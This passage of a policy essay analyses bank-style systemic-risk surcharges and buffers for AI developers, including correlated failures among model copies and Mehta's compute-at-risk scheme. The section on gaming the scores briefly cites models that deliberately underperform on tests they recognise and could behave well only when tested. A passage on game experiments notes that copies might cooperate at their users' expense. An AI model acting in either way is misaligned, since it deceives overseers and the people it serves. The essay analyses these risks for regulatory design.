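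Scores this large do occur in banking when the sample is one country's banks. One of DORA's tests refers to nationally important banks that score above 3,000. In the global sample of at least 75 banks, the average score is at most about 133, close to the cut-off of 130. If six developers made up the whole sample, their average score would be 1,667, and any developer with more than 1.3 percent of the market would be over the cut-off. A regulator would need a different cut-off and could not use the bank data to choose it.

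A small sample also makes each score depend heavily on the other firms. If a rival with 20 percent of every category closed and its customers stopped using AI, the share of the developer in the table would rise from 36 to 45 percent and its score from 3,600 to 4,500, even though its own usage had not changed. Its surcharge on the extended Basel scale would rise by nine percentage points. If a bank with 3 percent of the global sample closed, the score of the bank with 340 points would rise only to about 350. Adding a seventh developer with a tenth of the enlarged total would lower the score in the table from 3,600 to 3,240, so developers would have good reason to argue about who belonged in the sample.

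Shares also understate the growth of a firm that is already dominant. If the bank with 340 points doubled in size while its rivals did not grow, its score would almost double, to about 657, leaving aside the cap on substitutability. If the developer doubled everything in the table, its score would rise by less than half, to about 5,240, because the totals would grow too. The largest developer would therefore face the weakest pressure to stop growing, in proportion to its size. Publishing the totals, as the Basel Committee does, would also be awkward, because with only two or three large developers, each could subtract its own figures and make a good guess at its rivals' business.

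A score based on fixed amounts, like the second American method, avoids all these problems. It would need regular adjustment, but if the number of the developer's agents doubled, that part of its score would double regardless of what its rivals did.

### Models that escape the count

Neither kind of score works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Röttger and colleagues would count users of these models wherever a large enough host serves them, even on a company's private network. They leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they expect such users to be too few to affect thresholds in the millions. That makes sense for counting people, but one person with rented chips could run thousands of agents without appearing in any report.

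Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) analysed a marketplace where programmers buy access to models from many companies. It found that Chinese open-weight developers' share of the text that the marketplace's leading suppliers processed rose from almost nothing to more than half in the year to April 2026. The marketplace's customers are probably more willing than most to try cheap models, and its figures don't include copies that people run themselves.

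Leaving out open-weight models makes the other developers look more important than they are. If the totals in the table missed a quarter of all use, the developer's true share would be 27 percent and its score 2,700. The surcharge would also give customers a reason to switch to models whose use the regulator could not count, because developers who paid it would pass on some of the cost.

It is unclear who should pay the surcharge for copies that people run themselves. The original developer may earn nothing from them and cannot switch them off. Woodward and Rogoyski see open-weight models as a partial safeguard against another sudden withdrawal, since no government order can stop a copy already running on someone's own machines. But if the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can update only the version it hosts, and everyone else has to hear about the flaw and install the fix themselves.

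## Whether copies of one model fail together

A surcharge on size makes sense only if a thousand agents running on one model are more dangerous than a thousand unconnected agents. If agents failed independently, their losses would average out, and the largest developer would need the least money per agent to cover them. So the case for a surcharge depends on how often copies of one model fail at the same time, and on whether models from different developers also fail together.

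### Why the risk per agent stops falling

Let *n* agents each have an uncertain loss with standard deviation *σ*, and let *r* be the correlation between the losses of any two of them. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the total loss is

*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²

The first term adds up the agents' own variances, and the second adds the covariance of every pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss per agent:

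*σ*²(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + *rσ*²

As *n* grows, the first part shrinks towards zero, but the second part does not depend on *n*. The table shows the standard deviation per agent for agents that pay suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1,000 failure in any month.

| Agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.50 | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| 10 | $31.46 | $32.85 | $43.37 |
| 1,000 | $3.15 | $10.43 | $31.61 |
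| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $9.95 | $31.46 |

With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a thousand agents spread risk about as well as ten independent ones, and adding another 999,000 barely helps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, proves a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. When agents share a model, adding more of them cannot reduce expected shortfall below a fixed floor.

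This supports a charge proportional to the number of agents, but not yet a rate that rises with size, as the bank surcharge's does. A rising rate would require either that damage grow faster than the number of failures, as it does when 1,000 businesses all need a temporary bookkeeper on the same morning, or that joint failures become more likely as a model spreads. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that they might, because an attacker who finds a way to subvert a model gains more if more agents use that model, while the effort of finding the attack may stay the same. The most popular model is therefore also the most attractive target.

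A correlation can stay hidden for years. The 0.1 in the table could come from a common cause, such as a bad update, that makes all 1,000 agents fail together about once in 83 years, in addition to about nine unrelated failures in an ordinary month. Someone who watched these agents for ten years would have an 89 percent chance of never seeing the joint failure, and could reasonably conclude that the agents were independent. Loss records are therefore a poor guide to whether copies fail together, and most of the evidence comes from tests.

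### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often models give the same wrong answers to exam questions. On the larger leaderboard, with 349 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had chosen at random. On the smaller one, with 71 models, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

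Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this. They gave 38 models questions from ten families of benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the agreement expected from the pair's error rates and from how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other 36 models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was about 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Models therefore do agree on errors more than chance predicts, but considerably less than the raw percentages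 suggest.

Copies of one model should agree more than this, since they have identical parameters and differ only in their instructions, their inputs and the randomness in how they generate text. The closest to copies in Kim and colleagues' data are two Llama models, one apparently built from the other. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. But two copies can make the same mistake only if they face similar situations. The agents that pay suppliers mostly handle different invoices, so on an ordinary day their mistakes would be scattered. They would fail together only when something affected all of them at once.

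Whether models from different developers also fail together depends on what they have in common. Kim and colleagues tested several explanations at once. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company, 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture, and 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was 13.5 points higher for the same difference in accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company.

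Models from different companies can also fail together. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A regulator who treated the two models as separate sources of risk would probably be mistaken.

Models from different companies agree partly because their developers train on much of the same text. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analysed a simplified version of this mathematically, using classifiers rather than language models. If the data contain no example of some rare case, every model trained on them may get that case wrong. Training again on the same data does not help. More independent data does, though a lot may be needed. If a data set is just large enough to leave a 37 percent chance of missing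 the rare case, cutting that chance to 0.1 percent takes about seven times as much data. If the mistake instead comes from randomness in training, repeated training runs can produce models that fail on different cases.

People who learn the same things also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers independently write versions of one program, hoping the versions would rarely fail together. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A regulator should therefore worry about how much more correlated errors become when models replace people.

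### Three forecasters with nearly the same errors

The highest correlation in this literature comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

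The correlation of 0.77 cannot go straight into the variance formula, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome, 0 or 1, is the same for all three models, which raises the correlation even if their forecasts have nothing in common. If two people picked probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions where 40 percent of the answers were "yes", their errors would have a correlation of about 0.79. The human figures are comparable only if the earlier work used the same definition on the same kind of question.

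Spiro's three models were also trained on text that may have contained some of the answers. All three were confident and correct on 27 percent of the questions, a sign of such leakage, but excluding those questions barely changed the correlation. The main results come from one prompt wording, though Spiro found similar patterns with other wordings on some of the questions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

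Spiro also tested whether the models' errors were spreading to people, which would make a joint failure larger than the number of agents suggests. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than movement towards the truth could explain. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a small effect. The models' errors by topic also resembled the errors people made before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 over only five topics, so the models may have learned some of their shared mistakes from people.

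### A market in which every trader read the same rumor

Unlike an exam answer, an agent's action can change the conditions that other agents face. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were agents. All the agents in a given market ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0.

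When the agents received an accurate signal of the value, their similarity helped, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the traders grew. Ross and colleagues then showed every agent, in every round, eight comments falsely claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, the price strayed further from the true value as the agents' share grew. In markets without random traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times the gap in a market made up only of random traders. When the comments were neutral, every order the agents placed pushed the price toward the true value. With the false comments, 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

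This is good evidence that many agents can go wrong together when they all believe the same falsehood. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because the agents also shared their information. No market mixed agents from several developers, so we can't tell whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues' own analysis suggests that a mixture would remove only the errors specific to one model family, not those from a common environment. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the agents failed partly because they followed bad instructions.

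In a separate test, Ross and colleagues examined how seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios, after removing the part of each model's behavior explained by the gap between price and value. The remaining behavior was correlated across models. Averaging over an unlimited number of models would lower its variance only from 0.021 to 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5. Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, but having the same developer made no significant difference.

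The result on capability agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on exams. The result on developers is much less secure. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them form 21 pairs, only three of which are from the same company. That is too few to show much either way. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the statistical tests look stronger than they are. Tieman and Markou avoided this problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

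### The case for letting everyone use one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that people worry too much about everyone using the same algorithm. They mostly discuss hiring, where the usual complaint is that an applicant rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If every firm uses the same ranking and the top-ranked candidate takes a job at one of them, the next firm hires the second-ranked candidate, and as many people are hired as if each firm had its own ranking.

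That argument does not carry over to losses. The number of jobs is limited, but any number of suppliers can go unpaid on the same morning. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit, noting that film juries with a single ranking could all give their prizes to the same actor, and they leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to later work. Even in hiring, the result depends on what is measured. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random, around 20 percent got none.

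Their point about information is more relevant to a surcharge. In their simulations, an algorithm that pooled the information of several others chose slightly better candidates than the separate algorithms did. A single model that draws on more information might also fail less often. Suppose 1,000 businesses can use either many unrelated models, each of which fails in 1 percent of months, or one shared model that fails half as often but takes all of them down together. The shared model halves the expected number of failures, but it is still the worse choice if each failure does more than twice as much damage when everyone fails at once. Whether a common model is dangerous therefore depends on how steeply the damage rises as more businesses fail together, and no one has measured that for agents.

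Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm is easier to check for discrimination than many interacting algorithms. The same might be true of other faults. A developer that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can fix every copy in a day, but a bad update reaches every copy just as quickly.

They also expect competition to limit the harm, because a firm gains by finding information that its rivals lack. I don't expect this to help much with large losses, for a reason that Ross and colleagues describe as a collective action problem. A business that chose a less capable model to avoid failing along with its competitors would bear all the disadvantages of that choice, while much of the benefit would go to suppliers and others outside the deal.

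### Mistakes and broken commitments

The experiments so far measure correlated error, which overlaps only partly with correlated defection, where agents break commitments together. An agent that pays the wrong account breaks a commitment even if it meant well, but a bad forecast does not break one unless someone promised an accurate forecast. An agent can also break a commitment without making a mistake, because breaking it looks like the better option, and a test of accuracy would not reveal that tendency.

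Models from different developers that miss the same exam questions may still respond quite differently to a chance to cheat. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies and generations play competitive games in similar ways but differ in how much they cooperate.

The closest experiments on how copies treat each other use small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play it once, after telling them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. At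 100 percent similarity, six of the nine always cooperated, and they had started doing so somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. The reason they gave was mostly selfish, that if the other player was going to make the same choice, defecting would only lead to both defecting.

The other models followed no common pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 percent of the time when similarity was 80 percent, and it stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. With more than two players, it was much harder to get any of the models tested to cooperate.

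It is unclear whether this would benefit bondholders. Copies that recognise each other may be more likely to keep promises to each other, but the unpaid suppliers are not copies. Two copies could also cooperate at their users' expense, for instance if one was buying for one company and the other was selling for another. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so the claim of similarity did not have to be true to affect them.

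In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models chose alike more often than people did, even when they gained nothing by agreeing, and did much worse than people when rewarded for choosing differently. This suggests a different danger, that after a joint failure a thousand agents might all try to hire the same bookkeeper.

None of these experiments measures correlated defection at scale, and apparently no published experiment does. One would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several hundred agents separate promises to keep, offer them all the same reason to break those promises on the same day, and compare groups that run on one model with groups that run on several.

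### What a charge on each developer would miss

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents from different firms may converge on the same strategy without agreeing to, because similar models learned from overlapping data. If so, spreading customers among developers helps less than it seems to. If the correlation is 0.10 between copies of one model and 0.06 between models from different developers, the standard deviation per agent in the earlier example is about $31 with very many agents on one model. Dividing the agents equally among six developers lowers it to $26. If the developers' failures were unrelated, it would fall to $13.

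If several developers' models fail together and damage grows faster than the number of failures, a surcharge based on the harm each developer could do alone would be too small. Suppose six developers have 1,000 agents each, and the failure of 1,000 agents does $3 million of damage. If each developer posts a $3 million bond, the bonds total $18 million. That would cover all six failing together if damage were proportional to the number of failures. If damage instead grows with the number of failures raised to the power of 1.5, it comes to $44 million, and the bonds cover about 41 percent of it. Pooling the six bonds would not close the gap, because all six would pay out at once.

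The regulator could instead set each bond at a sixth of the joint damage, or about $7.3 million. Developers would object, with some justification, that they were paying for their rivals' faults, but each would also be adding to the damage the others did. A footprint score makes the problem worse among small developers, since one below the cut-off would post no bond even if its model failed at the same time as the market leader's.

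A surcharge would be better targeted if developers paid more when their models fail in the same places as others. Tieman and Markou's method needs only a model's outputs, so a regulator could use it without seeing anyone's training data. But the choice of measure would matter a lot. They compared models' answers using a file compressor, counting two texts as similar if they could be stored together in little more space than one. On this measure alone, models whose answers looked more different were slightly more likely to fail together. A greater distance predicted more independent failures only after Tieman and Markou removed the part that came from how often each character appeared. If a regulator used the uncorrected distance, a developer could lower its surcharge by changing its model's style, even if the model kept failing in the same places as others.

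## Proposals to hold AI developers to bank-style buffers

Several writers have tried to adapt the bank rules to AI developers, though few have proposed a formula. Mehta's proposal is the most developed. Its tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" would include any laboratory whose capabilities, share of computing power or place in other companies' systems would make its failure serious for the whole AI sector. Mehta gives the tier no weights or cut-off score. The numbers in the design apply to individual models, and the buffers they set limit what a laboratory may do with a model.

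The design covers models that developers run internally, for research, testing and their own production work. Mehta starts with these models and leaves released ones to a later phase because laboratories usually run their most capable versions in-house before selling them, the law barely regulates purely internal tools, and a separate internal regime avoids regulating released products twice. The scope would include the two incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test attacked outside organisations, but not the 1,000 agents that pay suppliers, because customers run those agents.

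### Three scores for one model

The first score is "effective compute-at-risk", a rough measure of how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computation used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act at all to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect, with 1 for the most widely deployed model. *R* is broader than the EU's notion of reach, which counts only people who deal with a model directly.

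Because the factors multiply, a very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of *R* for any model above a certain capability level and has the regulator recalculate the score whenever the model gains new connections.

Basing a surcharge on *R* would be a serious flaw, because the market leader could grow without a higher surcharge. The most widely deployed model has an *R* of 1, and if its use doubled, its *R* would still be 1. Meanwhile a smaller rival's *R* would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, although nothing about the rival had changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and it may be one when comparing models in a single month.

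The second score, "cumulative red-team hours", totals the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by each tester's independence from the laboratory and access to the model. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, the ability to fine-tune it 0.7, access with raised usage limits 0.4 and ordinary access 0.2. Mehta calls these weights placeholders.

The third score, for "alignment robustness", runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

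### The case of Model X

Mehta works through an invented case, a research agent called Model X that a systemically important laboratory runs for its own staff.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3 × 10^26 operations | None given | The laboratory disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 | Many tools, lasting memory and long tasks, but no right to release code on its own |
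| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 | About 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a system that feeds production software |

The best estimates give Model X a score of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta's rule, however, uses the upper end of each range, so that a laboratory gets a higher score if it withholds information. That gives 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25. The top tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only because of the uncertainty.

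Model X's tier depends more on the uncertainty about its reach than on the laboratory's incomplete account of the tools it can use, to which Mehta attributes the result. If the laboratory established that the model's autonomy was exactly 0.70, the score would be 5.25 × 10^25, still in the top tier. If it instead established a reach of 0.15 and left the autonomy uncertain, the score would be about 3.8 × 10^25, well below the top tier's threshold. A full account of the tools would therefore not lower the model's tier unless the laboratory also showed where the model's output goes.

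The testing record looks generous until the weights apply.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 hours short. It also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses reliably in short tests but less reliably on long tasks. All the thresholds are illustrative.

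The laboratory then has to cut the model off from outside systems that are not on an approved list, and stop it from writing to the production pipeline until an independent audit is complete. It may not give the model more users or more tools. It must also pay for a round of independent evaluation before the regulator reconsiders the tier.

That last control matters more than the hour count. A fully independent evaluator with full access could close the gap in 412 hours, but the laboratory's own red team could close it in 1,373, or about three and a half weeks' work for ten people. That expense would be very small for a company that can afford to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

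### Limits instead of money

Mehta describes laboratories as "posting" larger buffers for riskier models, as banks do. These buffers consist of time, restrictions and money spent on testing, and there is no fund from which a victim could claim.

In one respect, though, these controls are more like bank capital than a bond would be, because cutting a model off from the internet limits the harm it can do even if the laboratory is careless. A regulator could use both, and lower the bond for developers that accept stricter limits. But such limits get harder to impose once customers run the model. A laboratory can stop its own agent from writing to a pipeline, but a customer's payroll agent has to be able to send payments.

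### A reserve based on sales

A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI has proposed a reserve of actual money, based on how banks manage trading risk. After 2008, banks gave their risk managers more say over traders, and capital rules made each risky position cost something from the day a trader took it on. AI laboratories also employ alignment teams to work on risk, but pay them partly in the laboratory's own stock, so those researchers profit from releases they might need to delay.

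Under the proposal, each laboratory would hold a percentage of its revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill usage. The percentage would depend on the model.

| Model | Share of its behaviour that anyone can formally prove | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, restricted to one field | More than 80 percent of outputs | 1–3% |
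| General, with outside audits and testing | Some | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | Little or none | 20–35% or more |

A laboratory with $10 billion of token revenue would hold $100 million to $300 million for the safest kind of model, and $2 billion to $3.5 billion or more for the riskiest. The trader expects that if riskier models tied up more money, investors would value the laboratory lower, giving it a reason to make its models verifiable before selling them widely.

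The required reserve grows with sales, but the rate doesn't, so this is a capital requirement without a surcharge for size. Revenue is also an imprecise measure of how much people depend on a model. A free chatbot funded by advertising, or an open-weight model that thousands of companies run themselves, might earn no token revenue and require no reserve. The most capable agents would probably all fall in the bottom row, which has the highest reserve, because nobody can yet prove much about how they will behave. Careful and careless developers would then face nearly the same rate.

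One critic replied that banks hold capital because their lending exposes the economy to direct losses, whereas AI companies do not create that exposure. The critic added that people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods, and a financial reserve seems irrelevant to those fears. The trader agreed that those harms matter more, but answered that money is the tool policymakers have. The trader also argued that fines would be weaker, because a company would not want to set money aside for a fine it may never receive.

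The reply has merit. A fine or a lawsuit influences a developer only if people survive to enforce it. A reserve that grows with a model's assessed risk costs the developer money every year, so it could discourage even a risk of extinction, provided that the assessment was roughly right. The harder question is whether anyone can make such an assessment. The trader also suggested charging the companies that use AI instead, so that developers would have to compete on safety to win their business. One advantage is that these companies know what they allow their agents to do, which developers often don't.

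### A line at 5 percent of computing power

Other proposals identify who should face stricter rules but do not specify amounts. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater would treat any company with more than about 5 percent of American or global AI computing power as a "systemically important institution", according to *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Regulators might also cap the computing power that one company may hold, much as some financial markets limit the size of a trader's position.

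A 5 percent threshold is simple, and at most 19 companies could exceed it at once. It is much higher than the cut-off for banks, where a score of 130 corresponds to an average share of 1.3 percent. But it would identify the companies that hold the chips, so a cloud company that rents chips to five developers could be on the list while none of the developers was. That is the wrong target for correlated failure, because a model has the same flaws whichever cloud it runs on.

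A cap is useful because it would limit even a profitable AI developer, which could meet a surcharge and keep growing, as profitable banks did. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends both caps and surcharges, along with reverse stress testing, which starts from a collapse of the system and works back to possible causes. Reverse stress testing would suit AI developers because they have no long record of losses from which to estimate a buffer.

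HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that Bridgewater's executives have also proposed a 35 percent tax on AI use, which they think could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the revenue to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. This would do little for the victims of a model's failure, even if the government kept some shares to compensate them, because the shares would fall in value just when the victims needed the money.

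Chin and colleagues suggested obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance for yet another reason. They worry about a few companies gathering so much capacity that governments can neither let them fail nor resist their influence. They cite the whole set of rules for G-SIBs, including loss-absorbing debt and plans for winding up a bank, and they admire the empty top bucket as a standing deterrent to growth. They do not say what an AI company would have to hold.

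### Where the comparison with banks fails

Mehta lists four ways the analogy with banking fails. The first is that "AI capital" does not appear on any balance sheet. When one bank lends another $100 million, the loan is an asset in one bank's accounts and a debt in the other's, so an auditor can compare the two. A robustness score of 0.62 has no matching entry. Training computation comes closest to being auditable, because it leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts, but autonomy and reach are matters of judgment.

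Markets also do not continuously reprice the risk that a model will misbehave. This is a problem for the former trader's proposed reserve, which relies on investors to reward safe laboratories. Bondholders and trading partners watch a bank because they lose money if it fails, but an AI company's shareholders lose only what the company has to pay. If its model did $5 billion of damage to strangers and courts made the company pay $1 billion, its value should fall by about $1 billion plus the cost of any damage to its reputation. Share prices could therefore reinforce a charge that a regulator had already set, but they would reflect little of the harm that nobody charges for.

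Bank surcharges also adjust too slowly for AI. The increases that take effect for two banks in January 2027 are based on figures from the end of 2024. Mehta expects AI capabilities to change in cycles of weeks to quarters, so a charge with a two-year delay would apply to models that their developer had already withdrawn. The proposal would instead base the ordinary buffer on a window of weeks to a few quarters and tighten it immediately after certain events, such as a model passing a threshold on a test for dangerous abilities.

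Last, if bank buffers fail, a central bank can act as lender of last resort and lend enough to stop a panic. Mehta sees no equivalent once a misaligned system has spread. A government can order a company to switch a model off, as the United States in effect did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but that doesn't reverse payments, recover stolen data or stop copies that other people run. Good controls beforehand therefore matter more.

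The fifth difference, for a surcharge, is that the victims are mostly outsiders. Even an accurate ratio of capital to assets would not reflect their losses until someone sued.

Mehta anticipates the objection that, with so much missing, the scheme would offer false assurance because its ratios and tiers look rigorous but rest on guesses. Mehta replies that the design adopts the purpose of bank rules but not their form, and that its scores are first attempts, which exercises with simulated incidents should correct or discard. Banks also needed decades of reporting before anyone could measure the connections between them. This is a fair defence of a voluntary pilot, but it would be much weaker if a regulator used the scores to decide who owes billions of dollars, because a court would want to know why 0.75 is the right number.

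### How laboratories could game the scores

Firms have an incentive to game any formula that determines what they pay, and banks have done so for years. Mehta treats this as the most important weakness in the design and adopts bank regulators' remedies. Published tables would specify how to score autonomy and reach, so that two trained evaluators would arrive at the same score. Laboratories would disclose both their own score and the one from the tables, and outside auditors could penalise serious misreporting.

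The tables would work like the Basel rule that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets can't count for less than 72.5 percent of the standard estimate. Mehta sets no percentage for AI. At the banks' rate, a laboratory that scored its model at 2 × 10^25 when the tables gave 6 × 10^25 would have to use 4.35 × 10^25. That is more than double its own figure but still below the top tier in Mehta's example, so an AI rule would need a stricter floor or would have to exclude the laboratory's own estimates. American regulators are moving away from such checks. Money and Banking objects that one of the 2026 capital proposals would let the largest banks calculate their requirements by one method, instead of using two and meeting the higher result as they do now.

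The robustness score looks easiest to game. It comes from a standing set of tests, so a laboratory could train a model on similar tasks. The model might also game the score itself. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised, and uses it to argue for independent testers with good access. A model with the same ability could behave well whenever it recognised a robustness test, and perfectly consistent behaviour would earn a perfect score. A regulator would have to keep some of the tests secret and replace them often.

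Mehta would tighten buffers across the industry when capabilities are advancing quickly and relax them when progress slows, much as some bank buffers follow the growth of credit. The signal would be recent growth in the combined compute-at-risk scores of the systemically important laboratories, together with results from tests of dangerous abilities and of agents. A laboratory that expected a surge might also rush a model out before the rules tightened, or hide its progress. Averaging over time reduces the reward for this, just as yearly averages would reduce banks' window dressing in December.

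Mehta also takes seriously the risk that the government could abuse the scheme. A regulator with detailed reports on every laboratory's models could use them for surveillance or to punish a company that had fallen out of favour. The American office proposed to receive these reports is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the same Commerce Department that forced the Fable 5 shutdown. Mehta therefore wants legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review of each designation, and an expiry date after which the scheme would end unless lawmakers renewed it.

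### The "backstop" remark and what a label might signal

Publishing a list of systemically important developers would also suggest that the government may be unable to let these companies fail. Lenders who believed this would charge them lower interest rates. The Federal Reserve intended the bank surcharge partly to offset the same advantage for large banks.

An early example of the problem came on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that the government might offer a "backstop" or guarantee for the loans behind the company's infrastructure. ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’* quotes her explaining that this would make borrowing cheaper and let the company take on more debt. She withdrew the word "backstop" within hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted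 guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had asked for a chip-making tax credit to be extended to data centres, and for loan guarantees or grants under a defence law. She suspected the company of tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that a rescue would become unavoidable. The White House had not replied by late January, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

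Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, thinks that OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail, whether or not a rescue comes. Investors sign deals more readily, and politicians hesitate to withdraw support from an industry whose collapse they would have to answer for. Leicht doubts that a rescue would follow. Governments saved carmakers to protect jobs and Lockheed for its military value, but OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would itself cast doubt on AI's strategic importance. Other companies could reuse the chips and data centres, and AI is unpopular with voters. In Leicht's view, Friar erred by drawing scrutiny to an idea that had worked better unspoken.

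An official list would make the idea explicit again, with a government's authority behind it. If a listed developer has $100 billion of debt and the label lowers its interest rate by half a percentage point, it saves $500 million a year. If money locked in a bond costs the developer five percentage points more than the bond earns, a $10 billion bond would cancel that saving. With a smaller bond, the developer would be better off on the list, leaving aside the cost of supervision.

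Altman's own comments show how easily accidents and financial failure can be confused. In an interview recorded in October 2025 and released on the day of Friar's remark about loans, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about government insurance for AI companies against accidents, on the model of nuclear power. Altman answered that for anything huge enough the government is "the insurer of last resort", and gave financial crises as the example, though he did not want it to write OpenAI's insurance policies (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025)).

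A developer that cannot repay its loans may still have models that work well, and the hospitals and banks using them would need someone to keep them running while the shareholders lost their money. When a model is misbehaving, customers would need someone to turn it off, even if its developer is rich. A winding-up plan designed to keep models running would be dangerous in this second case. Mehta's version of the banks' winding-up plans covers only the second case, since it consists of plans for retiring or shutting down a dangerous model.

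Debate over financial rescue resumed in November 2026 as AI shares fell. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, urged Congress to rule out a bailout in advance, and the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to promise the same. PERI's *No More Bailouts* would send failing AI firms and their creditors through bankruptcy without Federal Reserve money. Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the public to take over both companies if investors abandon them, with no golden parachute for executives or investors, because the companies are "too valuable to let die".

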